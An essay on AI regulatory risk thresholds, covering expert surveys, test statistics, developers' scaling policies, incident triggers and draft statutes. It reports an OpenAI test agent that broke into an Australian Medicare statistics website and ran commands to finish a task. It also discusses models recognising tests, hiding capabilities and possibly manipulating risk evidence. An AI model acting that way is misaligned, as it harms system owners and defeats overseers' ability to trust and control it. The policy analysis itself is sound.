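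Some proposals also include red lines, which forbid a capability whatever safeguards surround it. Self-replication is a common example.

### What experts think of thresholds

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, a white paper on the website of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They invited 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 researchers from outside it. Of these 379, 166 took part, in September and October 2024.

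| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| External actors should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds | 1.54 |
| Companies should examine a system further before deployment if it exceeds a risk threshold | 1.49 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |
| There should be a single threshold for unacceptable risk | −0.67 |
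| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Participants also disagreed that companies should set thresholds for now and governments should set them later, a statement that scored −1.03. They had no clear view on whether thresholds should be numerical, and 32% neither agreed nor disagreed, the highest neutral share for any statement.

Private-sector participants and everyone else disagreed most about compute thresholds. The private sector tended to reject them as a way to choose systems for further scrutiny (−0.17), while everyone else tended to accept them (0.79). The private sector also showed less support for requiring companies to notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.5 compared with 1.33). Perhaps 25 private-sector participants answered, so the size of these gaps is uncertain.

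The survey included no question about whether thresholds are a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that this may have implied that they are. Some of the 45 participants in a public consultation doubted that risk thresholds were practical because nobody can agree on how to determine the probability.

### Building an estimate from steps

A risk model breaks the route to harm into steps and estimates each one. For the virus example, an analyst might use these invented figures for one year:

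1. someone without training tries to make the virus: 20%;
2. the model gives that person a workable plan: 50%;
3. the person carries it out: 2%;
4. the virus gets out and spreads: 25%.

Multiplying the four figures gives 1 in 2,000. If each figure could be half or double the true value, the answer could be anywhere from 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 125. Independent errors would partly cancel, so a range from about 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 500 would be more typical. But an analyst who underestimates the model will probably set both the second and third figures too low, and those errors would not cancel.

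Each figure also has to be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. People who have tried to make a virus and obtained a plan are likely to be more determined than the average novice, so a trial with ordinary volunteers could understate the third figure. The calculation covers only one route, so the risk from a trained biologist who used the model to save time would need a separate calculation.

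Even so, a risk model is useful because it shows which step to investigate. Here the third figure matters a great deal, nobody has measured it, and a laboratory trial could make it more accurate.

Developers already make arguments of this kind in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed, and that the resulting catastrophic harm is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. A reader who took the first phrase to mean 5% and the second 60% would calculate a remaining risk of at most 2%. With 1% and 75%, the limit would be 0.25%. These small differences in interpretation change the result eightfold, so a regulator should insist on a number for each step.

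### Asking experts and forecasters

For steps that nobody can measure, the regulator has to ask people, and poor questions produce poor answers. In a report of February 2026, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of model use to argue that the risk from automated AI research was low. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, replied that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, because of the sample size, the coarseness of the questions and the way the survey framed them. METR's earlier research had also found that it is hard to get calibrated answers to surveys like this one. (If forecasters are calibrated, the things they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time.)

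A regulator can avoid some of these problems by questioning experts separately before they confer, and by asking about one step at a time. It should also decide in advance how to combine the answers, because choosing a method after seeing the estimates amounts to choosing the outcome. Suppose four advisers put the chance that a model is dangerous at 5%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. The average is about 1.5%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the four figures and takes the fourth root, is about 0.27%. Neither method is obviously right, but in the earlier example with a $100 billion loss, the average would justify immediate suspension and the geometric mean only a test.

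Forecasts have also underestimated AI progress, which matters for regulation. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's staff did not expect to find that AI was substantially speeding up research at Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected progress in 2026 to be 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast as before, but METR estimated that it was about twice as fast.

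Forecasting can still be useful after one surprise. Regulators can soon check forecasts about the next few months against what happens, unlike the disputed estimates of the probability of human extinction. A regulator could ask its advisers every quarter which tests the next models will pass, then give more weight to the advisers who turn out to be right.

### What a clean test can prove

Suppose testers try to get past a model's safeguard n times and fail every time. The success rate might really be zero, or it might be low enough that they were unlucky. If the true rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

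(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

If none of 300 attempts to defeat a safeguard succeeds, testers can be reasonably confident that its failure rate is below 1%, because a safeguard that failed 1% of the time would withstand all 300 only about one time in twenty. They would need 3,000 attempts without a success to support a bound of 0.1%, and three million to support a bound of one in a million. If one of the 300 attempts succeeded, the bound would rise from 1% to about 1.6%.

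This makes low limits very expensive to verify when the tests involve people. In the earlier calculation, the limit was a 1% chance that a novice using the model would make the virus. To show directly that a model meets this limit, a developer would need to have about 300 novices attempt the laboratory work, and all of them would have to fail.

A rate below 1% may also be dangerous if people can try repeatedly. If a safeguard fails on 1% of attempts, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through. The bound holds only if the tests resemble real use. Three hundred versions of the same question are closer to one test than to 300, and a determined attacker will look for questions that work rather than choose them at random.

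### Updating an estimate after a test

A test result should change an earlier estimate, not replace it. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerous. As in the earlier example, the test detects 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones.

If 5% of such models are dangerous, 10,000 of them would include 500 dangerous ones. The test would flag 400 of those and miss 100. It would also flag 475 of the 9,500 safe models and clear the other 9,025. A positive result would therefore raise the estimate from 5% to about 46% (400 of the 875 flagged models are dangerous), and a negative result would lower it to about 1% (100 of the 9,125 cleared models are dangerous).

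Even after a positive result from quite a good test, therefore, the model is slightly more likely to be safe than dangerous. Under a strict "more probable than not" trigger, the regulator could not act, although the 46% probability of danger is well above the 25% break-even probability for the $1 billion harm.

The starting estimate matters as much as the test. A regulator that started with an estimate of 0.1% would reach only 1.6% after the same positive result. The regulator should record its starting estimate before the test, or the parties will argue about it once they know the result.

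A second positive result would raise the probability from 46% to 93% if the two tests were independent. They rarely are, because tests with similar questions tend to produce the same errors.

The detection rate is also hard to establish, because testers need models they know to be dangerous. They can train a model to have a hidden capability and see whether other testers find it, but a planted capability may be easier or harder to find than one that arose by itself.

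### Why results may understate the danger

Testers can miss a capability if they do not try hard enough to bring it out. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model answer several times and keeping the best answer. The company thought these gaps were unlikely to have hidden much capability.

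By 2026, models were also becoming too capable for the tests. METR estimates the limits of a model's ability by giving it some tasks it can do and some it can't. But according to the newsletter Understanding AI, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability. In November, the METR update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

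Models that recognise tests cause a more serious problem. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often, and have stronger hidden capabilities, than the company believes. If test recognition cut the detection rate in the example from 80% to 40%, a negative result would lower the 5% estimate only to about 3%. If dangerous models always recognised the test and behaved like safe ones, neither a negative result nor the 3/n bound would be evidence of safety, however many times the testers repeated the test.

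The same report has a section in which Claude reviews the risk assessment. This review may catch mistakes, but a regulator should not count it as independent, because Claude is the model being assessed. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, warns that AI systems may come to do much of the research behind risk assessments and could manipulate the evidence.

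Developers also have a stake in the result. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Both versions may be accurate, but the public one left out how close the company was to a threshold in its own policy.

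Outside reviewers can correct for this only if they are free to publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to veto an October review of another part of the August report. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But a reviewer that depends on a company for access has a reason to soften its criticism, and METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

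Tests can overstate danger too. Most use well-defined tasks with answers that are easy to check, and a model that does well on them may struggle with messier work. Before adding a safety margin for a weakness in a test, a regulator should ask whether that weakness is likely to overstate or understate the danger.

### The "cannot rule out" standard

Since 2025 some developers have treated a model as having crossed the threshold when tests were inconclusive. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a set of protections against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes this as the first release at that level. The company had not established that the model needed the protections, but TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* reported that Anthropic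 could not rule out the risks they were meant to address. Anthropic explained that its policy allowed it to apply a higher standard even when it was not sure the model required it, and that it might remove the protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's threshold was whether the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. The company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this, but treated it as if it could. The safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and flagging potentially unsafe ones for expert review, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI later applied the same reasoning to GPT-5.

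A "cannot rule out" standard puts the burden of proof on the developer, which is easier to defend for a filter on a narrow range of questions than for a ban. The standard is also easier to meet than "plausible", because it requires no evidence of a route to harm. Every model would meet it if it were read literally, since no number of clean tests brings the upper bound on the risk down to zero. A statute would therefore have to specify what counts as ruling out a danger. For example, it could apply when a developer cannot show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of novices would succeed with the model's help. The model in the virus example would meet that condition, because nobody has run the laboratory trial.

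Even a well-drafted capability threshold can stop being useful as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It had already promised to write a report on sabotage risk for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Comparing a model with an earlier one is easier than judging whether it has crossed an absolute limit, and a developer can't avoid the report by being optimistic about an uncertain test.

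The July policy takes a similar approach to sabotage by AI systems. Its threshold requires only that a system could "plausibly" make a later catastrophe much more likely. The developer should then argue that this will not happen. The argument can be fairly simple while the risk is only plausible, but it must become more thorough as the risk gets harder to rule out.

### A threshold met on expected progress

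In November 2026 Anthropic declared, based on what it expected to happen, that it had met a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. This capability worries the company because other dangerous capabilities could then arrive very quickly.

There are two ways to meet the definition. One is to have models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at double both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. For this second way, it must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The definition thus uses "expect" for the speed, "plausible" for the cause and "likely" for the further acceleration.

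The choice of quantity also makes a large difference, because doubling the rate of progress (making two years' progress in one) is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that researchers might have to work about ten times as fast to double the rate of progress, because progress also depends on computing power and new ideas get harder to find. This figure is very uncertain, but if the policy had referred to researchers' productivity, Anthropic would probably have met the threshold much earlier.

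#### What METR found

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR reached its conclusions. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

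The main public evidence is an index that combines benchmark scores. It had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Treating that interval as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that the pace of progress had at least doubled. That is borderline for a "likely" trigger and easily enough for a "plausible" one.

The interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers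 speed up.

People who saw similar evidence also disagreed about whether the threshold had been crossed. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but thought it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, took the public report to show that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by November.

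#### What Anthropic decided

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces Anthropic's position through the documents for its stock market listing. On 2 November, Anthropic said that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 9 November, it said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The next day, it said that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The last two statements are compatible because the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

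The advantage of acting on expectations is speed. Benchmark scores lag, as bank capital does, because they reflect faster research only after it has produced a better model. Anthropic admitted in the same documents that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

The disadvantage is that outsiders have even less to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and METR could not publish the company's forecasts. Anthropic's forecast led it to declare the threshold met, but another developer could just as easily forecast that it would stay below a threshold, and nobody outside could show that the forecast was unreasonable. A regulator that wants to use "observe or expect" in a law would therefore need access to the developer's internal forecasts, including old ones, to check how accurate they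 have been.

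## Setting a separate threshold for each regulatory measure

A developer can hand over its internal forecasts at very little cost, whereas suspending a model could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. If a statute sets one threshold for both, either the forecasts will be too hard to obtain or the suspension will be too easy to impose. A statute could instead rank the measures by cost and by how easily the regulator can undo them, and give each its own threshold.

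The table does this for five measures. The time limits are only illustrative.

| Measure | Trigger | Evidence that suffices | Burden of proof | Duration | If time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Plausible | One specific lead, such as a test score or a tip-off | Regulator, who need only state the lead | 14 days to answer | Regulator may order a test |
| Order a test | Plausible | A route to harm that is more than theoretical | Regulator; developer may rebut | 30 days | If the developer is late, release waits; if the regulator is late, a hosted release goes ahead |
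| Attach conditions to release | Plausible; the reasonable worst case determines how strict | A positive test, or a key step that nobody has tested | Developer, once the regulator has shown a route | Six months | Conditions lapse unless the regulator renews them with reasons |
| Suspend | Reasonable worst case, with a minimum probability | An estimate above the threshold for a harm of that size | Regulator to start; developer to end it early | 90 days, renewable on fresh findings | A hosted model returns under conditions |
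| Order withdrawal | Likely that the risk exceeds a level set by statute | Independent tests, examined at a hearing | Regulator | Permanent, but the developer may reapply | The suspension ends and conditions apply |

"Plausible" suits the first two measures because their purpose is to find out how probable the harm is. The D.C. Circuit reasoned the same way about chemical tests.

The word also suits conditions on release, but regulators can't tell from it how strict those conditions should be. In the virus example, a contained outbreak might justify a filter on virology questions, while a pandemic might justify checking the identity of everyone who asks them. It is fair to put the burden of proof on the developer because most users would notice no difference, and the developer can get the conditions lifted by paying for the missing laboratory trial.

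A suspension affects every user, so the regulator should have to justify starting one. If it could renew a suspension without new findings, it could keep a model off the market for years without meeting the test for withdrawal. "Likely" is a workable standard for withdrawal if the regulator must show that a significant risk likely exists, as in the *Benzene* case, and not that the harm itself is likely.

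### One model through the whole sequence

Suppose the regulator puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 5%. The expected loss from a dangerous model over the next 90 days is either $1 billion or $100 billion. As before, a suspension costs $200 million and averts 80% of the loss, restricting the model to vetted users costs $40 million and averts 50%, and a $2 million test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones.

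Suppose also that demanding documents costs $100,000, and that the documents would raise enough suspicion for the regulator to test half of dangerous models and a tenth of safe ones. The thresholds are then as follows.

| Decision | $1 billion loss | $100 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents | Above 0.3% | Above 0.003% |
| Order a test | Above 1.1% | Above 0.01% |
| Suspend without waiting for a test | Above 83% | Above 2.5% |
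| With no more tests to come, restrict rather than release | Above 8% | Above 0.08% |
| With no more tests to come, suspend rather than restrict | Above 53% | Above 0.53% |

The last row comes from comparing the two net benefits. With the $1 billion loss, suspension is better when 800p − 200 > 500p − 40 (in millions of dollars), which is when p is above 53%.

Giving the regulator an intermediate option, restriction, changes the thresholds for both testing and immediate suspension. The threshold for testing falls from 2.4% to 1.1% in the $1 billion case, because a positive result can lead to a restriction that costs a fifth as much as a suspension. The threshold for immediate suspension rises from 61% to 83%, because the regulator no longer has to allow full release after a negative result. A legislature that gives its regulator only the power to suspend therefore makes tests less useful and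 immediate suspensions more common.

At 5%, the regulator should demand documents whichever loss applies. If they leave the estimate unchanged, the two cases then diverge.

| Test results so far | Chance that the model is dangerous | $1 billion loss | $100 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | Leave on the market and test | Suspend at once and test |
| One positive | 46% | Restrict to vetted users and test again | Keep suspended; withdraw if the developer cannot repair it |
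| Two positive | 93% | Suspend; withdraw if the developer cannot repair it | Keep suspended; withdraw if the developer cannot repair it |
| One negative | 1.1% | Lift any limits | Keep suspended and test again |
| Two negative | 0.23% | Lift any limits | Restrict to vetted users |
| Three negative | 0.05% | Lift any limits | Lift any limits |

With the $1 billion loss, even a positive test does not justify a suspension. The new estimate of 46% is above the 25% at which suspending beats doing nothing, but below the 53% at which it beats restricting.

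With the $100 billion loss, one clean test isn't enough to end the suspension, because the remaining 1.1% probability is still about twice the 0.53% threshold. A statute that lifted every suspension after one clean test would be right for the smaller harm but would end this suspension too early. These figures assume the tests are independent, so the regulator should ask for a different kind each time, such as a laboratory trial after a written test.

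The regulator may not know which loss applies. If it gives the larger loss a 10% chance, the expected loss is $10.9 billion. With that expected loss and a 5% probability of harm, the regulator should test the model first, then suspend it if the result is positive or restrict it to vetted users if the result is negative.

### Why publishing weights needs a lower threshold for delay

In the earlier example of releasing a model's weights, a 90-day delay cost $200 million in benefits if the model was safe and prevented $10 billion in harm if it was dangerous. The delay was therefore better than immediate release when the probability of danger, p, was above about 2%. If the company instead hosts the model and can withdraw it after a tenth of that harm has occurred, a delay prevents only $1 billion in harm. It is then worthwhile only when 1,000p > 200(1 − p), or when p is above about 17%. If p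 is 5%, the regulator should let the company host the model but delay releasing the weights.

The higher threshold for hosting depends on someone noticing the harm and withdrawing the model in time. If half the harm occurred before the model was withdrawn, the threshold would fall to about 4%, and the regulator should delay the hosted release too. Theft of the weights could also make a hosted release as irreversible as a published one, so the regulator should make protection against theft a condition of hosting.

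Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, treat irreversibility as a separate reason to escalate an incident. They ask in turn whether anyone can contain the damage, regain control, restore the technical systems and restore society to its earlier state. Once a model's weights are published, no one can contain the damage.

What happens when the regulator misses a deadline should also depend on whether the company plans to host the model or release its weights. A hosted release can go ahead, because the regulator can still suspend it later. Weights should not be released automatically, because the release could not be undone. The statute could instead let the company host the model and require the regulator to ask a court for any further hold on the weights. The company could then earn money while it waited, and the regulator could not delay indefinitely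 by doing nothing.

### Triggers that rest on events

Some events justify a response before anyone has estimated a probability. If someone steals a model's weights, the regulator needs to know immediately, whether the chance of misuse is 1% or 50%. Gomez and colleagues propose three events that should lead to escalation even if no harm has followed:

- theft of a model's weights;
- loss of control by the developer;
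- help from a model with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Their precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report any case of smallpox, however few people are ill.

Current laws mostly require developers to report incidents only after harm has occurred. Under the EU's AI Act, nearly every kind of "serious incident" that developers must report involves actual harm, according to Gomez and colleagues. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, makes the theft of model weights reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury, and treats loss of control the same way, according to DWT's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Yet AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* explains that governments need such reports to intervene before incidents become catastrophes.

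A developer may discover that its weights were stolen without learning what the thief did with them. If a rule requires reporting only after harm, the developer might never know it had a duty to report. Gomez and Machado add in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that by the time someone confirms the harm, it may be too late to intervene. Developers usually see the danger first but have the least incentive to report it.

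California's legislators chose the narrower rule deliberately. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill was amended to limit some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". This spares the state from reports of trivial incidents, and an injury is easier to verify than a loss of control. But a theft of weights is not trivial, and a report takes so little effort that it is worth requiring even if most thefts lead to nothing.

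For the same reason, one of Gomez and colleagues' three conditions for acting before harm occurs is too strict for requiring a simple report. The conditions are that there is little time to intervene, that severe and irreversible harm is highly probable without action, and that nobody can see both the route to harm and its result. The second condition depends on the probability estimate that an event trigger is supposed to make unnecessary. It makes more sense as a guide for legislators deciding which events should lead to stronger measures.

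An event trigger also needs a standard of evidence. Gomez and colleagues tried their framework on ten incidents. It escalated five, produced a lesser alert for two and discarded three, including an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin. Their list of urgent events includes AI help with such a weapon, but the framework's first step is to establish whether AI was a cause, and nobody had confirmed that it was. A statute could close this gap by requiring a report when there is credible evidence of AI involvement. The trial was small, and the researchers classified the incidents themselves.

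Regulators should choose a measure that fits the event. Suspending a model does not stop people from using a stolen copy, so the useful responses to theft are to warn those who defend against the likely attacks and to make the developer secure its other models. If an agent escapes its developer's control, the regulator should be able to have it shut down at once. If a model has helped someone work on a weapon, blocking that kind of answer may be enough.

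A single event is sometimes the wrong unit for a threshold. EU rules require banks and other financial firms to add up computer incidents that share a cause, and Gomez and colleagues want the same for AI. Other harms are continuous. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. If any one such case could set off a trigger, the trigger would always be active and therefore useless. Gomez and colleagues suggest responding to an abnormal rise above a baseline, but there is not yet an agreed way to measure the baseline.

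### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was trying to find government spending per person on skin medicines in the Australian state of Victoria. When it could not find the figure, it broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and ran its own commands on the server. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the agent as an internal test model without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

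Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and texts released to the Australian parliament.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the website |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after reviewing old training and test runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
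| 11 September | Staff see the email during a daily check |
| 15 September | Staff confirm that the website has a security flaw |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute have now heard, nine days after the email |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach, then knew about it for at least 29 more before the government did. For another nine days, one agency had the email but the institute best able to understand it had not been told. Setting the threshold at "likely" or "plausible" would have made no difference at any point during this delay, because a regulator cannot apply either test without the facts.

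OpenAI did not report sooner because it wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have handled its response better. Wanting to be accurate is reasonable, but the website's flaw was still there in September, so someone else could have exploited it while OpenAI investigated.

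If developers had been required to send a preliminary notice within 72 hours of discovery, the news would have arrived nearly four weeks earlier. This duty would not have shortened the 54 days before discovery, so a statute also needs to say how often developers must check their agents' records. The notice should go to a contact point that is staffed day and night and required to forward it to the AI regulator.

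A trigger that required serious harm would not have let regulators act, even if the breach had been reported promptly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as calling the direct implications "minor". But the breach was strong evidence that the model might attack other systems when it could not complete a task. That evidence would have met a "plausible" trigger for demanding documents and ordering tests.

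California's law would not have helped much either. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* gives the law's reporting deadline as 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger, but the breach would probably not have qualified because nobody was hurt. After another hack involving OpenAI, the state's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

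"Loss of control" might not have covered the breach either, because OpenAI could presumably have switched the agent off at any time. A drafter could avoid that argument by naming something observable, such as an agent entering a computer system without the system owner's permission. Counting related incidents together would also have helped. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI's models had accessed the websites of four Australian agencies, and the company told the agencies on three different dates. A single regulator would have seen a pattern in these incidents, but each agency learned only about its own website.

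Australia now plans to fix some of this. The government accepted all 18 recommendations from an official review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that one is to "consider" mandatory reporting, with deadlines, of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents caused by agents. Another is to explore legal protection for developers who report incidents and near misses, which could encourage them to come forward early. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), a new regulator would enforce rapid notification and independent evaluation of models.

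### Whether low first steps lead to routine control

Developers may object that if the first trigger is easy to meet, a regulator will use it on everyone, and that demands for documents will lead to tests, then to conditions, until no company can release anything without permission. The Australian response gives this objection some support. Within two months of learning about a breach with minor direct effects, the government had announced a regulator with significant penalties and agreed to consider making it a criminal offence to fail to prevent harm by a model. However, Parliament would have to pass these powers openly. The objection is more worrying when a regulator expands its control under an existing law.

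Most uses of a low trigger will find nothing dangerous. If the regulator demands documents whenever the chance of danger is 0.3%, about 997 in every 1,000 demands will concern safe models. At $100,000 each, 1,000 demands cost $100 million, which is worth paying to find three models that could each cause $1 billion of harm. But this holds only if the regulator estimates risk honestly, because one that wanted to test everything could call every model a 5% risk.

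The statute can make that harder by requiring a new finding for each measure, so that a demand for documents never counts as evidence of danger. It can also require the regulator to pay for tests that find no danger, and to publish its estimates and results so that outsiders can compare them. If the regulator tests 200 models that it rates at 5%, the test should flag about 18. If it flags only about 10, the number of false positives expected from 200 safe models, the regulator has probably been exaggerating. This check would take years because there are few frontier models.

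Too many such safeguards would recreate the problem at Silicon Valley Bank, where supervisors accumulated findings but did not force the bank to change. The requirement for a new finding should therefore not protect a developer that ignores an order. If a developer misses a deadline for supplying documents, the regulator should be able to order a test without proving what the documents would have shown.

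Nearly every new frontier model may also eventually meet the "plausible" trigger for a test, which would make testing routine whatever the statute intended. It would then be more honest for the legislature to require a test of every such model, with a fixed fee and timetable, and to reserve individual findings for measures that limit what a company can release.

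## Writing the trigger into law: current AI statutes and bills

The main laws on frontier AI in December 2026 are the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The United States had no comparable federal law by late November, but members of Congress and one AI company had written competing proposals.

Two bills in the US House of Representatives date from July. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the commerce secretary suspend a model. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would give the homeland security secretary a similar power. In October, Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating its own draft. In November, three other House members outlined a SAFE AI Act, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended a shutdown power for the state.

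| Text | Harm that counts | Probability or timing | Evidence | Who decides | How long a halt lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 90–93 (law) | Systemic risk across the Union | "Reason to suspect" for an alert; "serious and substantiated concern" for mitigation | An evaluation of the model, for mitigation | European Commission | No fixed limit |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act (state laws) | In SB 53, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | In SB 53, "foreseeable and material risk" | Developers' own assessments and incident reports | Neither law lets a regulator halt a model | None |
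| FRONTIER Act, section 8 (bill) | Much the same as SB 53 | Foreseeable and material, and "present or impending" | A preliminary determination, then a written finding | Commerce secretary | 45 days, then 90, renewable |
| Anthropic's draft | Same numbers as SB 53 | Foreseeable and imminent | Outside evaluators must report such a risk | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | As the judge orders |
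| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Ten deaths, $100 million in damage, or certain events without harm | None, because the incident must already have happened | A determination that it happened | Homeland security secretary | No fixed limit |
| SAFE AI Act (outline) | "Serious" danger | "Immediate" danger | Bill text to follow | Federal government | Bill text to follow |
| California's recommendations | Danger from a model | "In an emergency" | For the legislature to settle | State government | For the legislature to settle |
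| UK committee's findings (no bill) | Undefined | Undefined | No right of access to models | Government should decide which risks are acceptable | No power to halt |

### Laws that require reports and laws that can stop a model

The "foreseeable and material risk" standard in California's SB 53 only determines what developers must assess and report, not when regulators can intervene. Developers must send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties if they break the law. A company could find a serious risk, report it, follow its own published safety plan and release the model anyway while fully complying with the law.

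New York's law is similar. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes both as requiring transparency and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares American state bills with international approaches and finds four recurring measures (safety plans, publication of those plans, risk assessment and risk mitigation), which do not include a power to suspend a model.

The EU's law goes further, in steps. A panel of independent scientists can alert the regulator when it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union. The Commission can demand documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model itself. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce it. Asking for that reduction requires stronger evidence than issuing an alert, but both standards are versions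 of "plausible".

However, Article 93 expressly applies the "serious and substantiated" standard only to requests for mitigation. It lets the Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate", without repeating the standard. A developer would argue that a recall must require at least as much evidence as a mitigation such as a filter, and a court might well agree. A drafter can avoid this argument by specifying a standard of evidence for each measure.

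### The FRONTIER Act's two stages

The FRONTIER Act uses SB 53's phrase "foreseeable and material" and adds a government power to go with it. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model helps with a weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The phrase is closer to "plausible" than to "likely", because a harm can be foreseeable without being probable, and "material" suggests only that the risk is large enough to matter. In the virus example, a regulator could call a one-in-twenty chance material and a developer could call a one-in-a-thousand chance immaterial, but the bill has no figure for deciding cases between those two probabilities.

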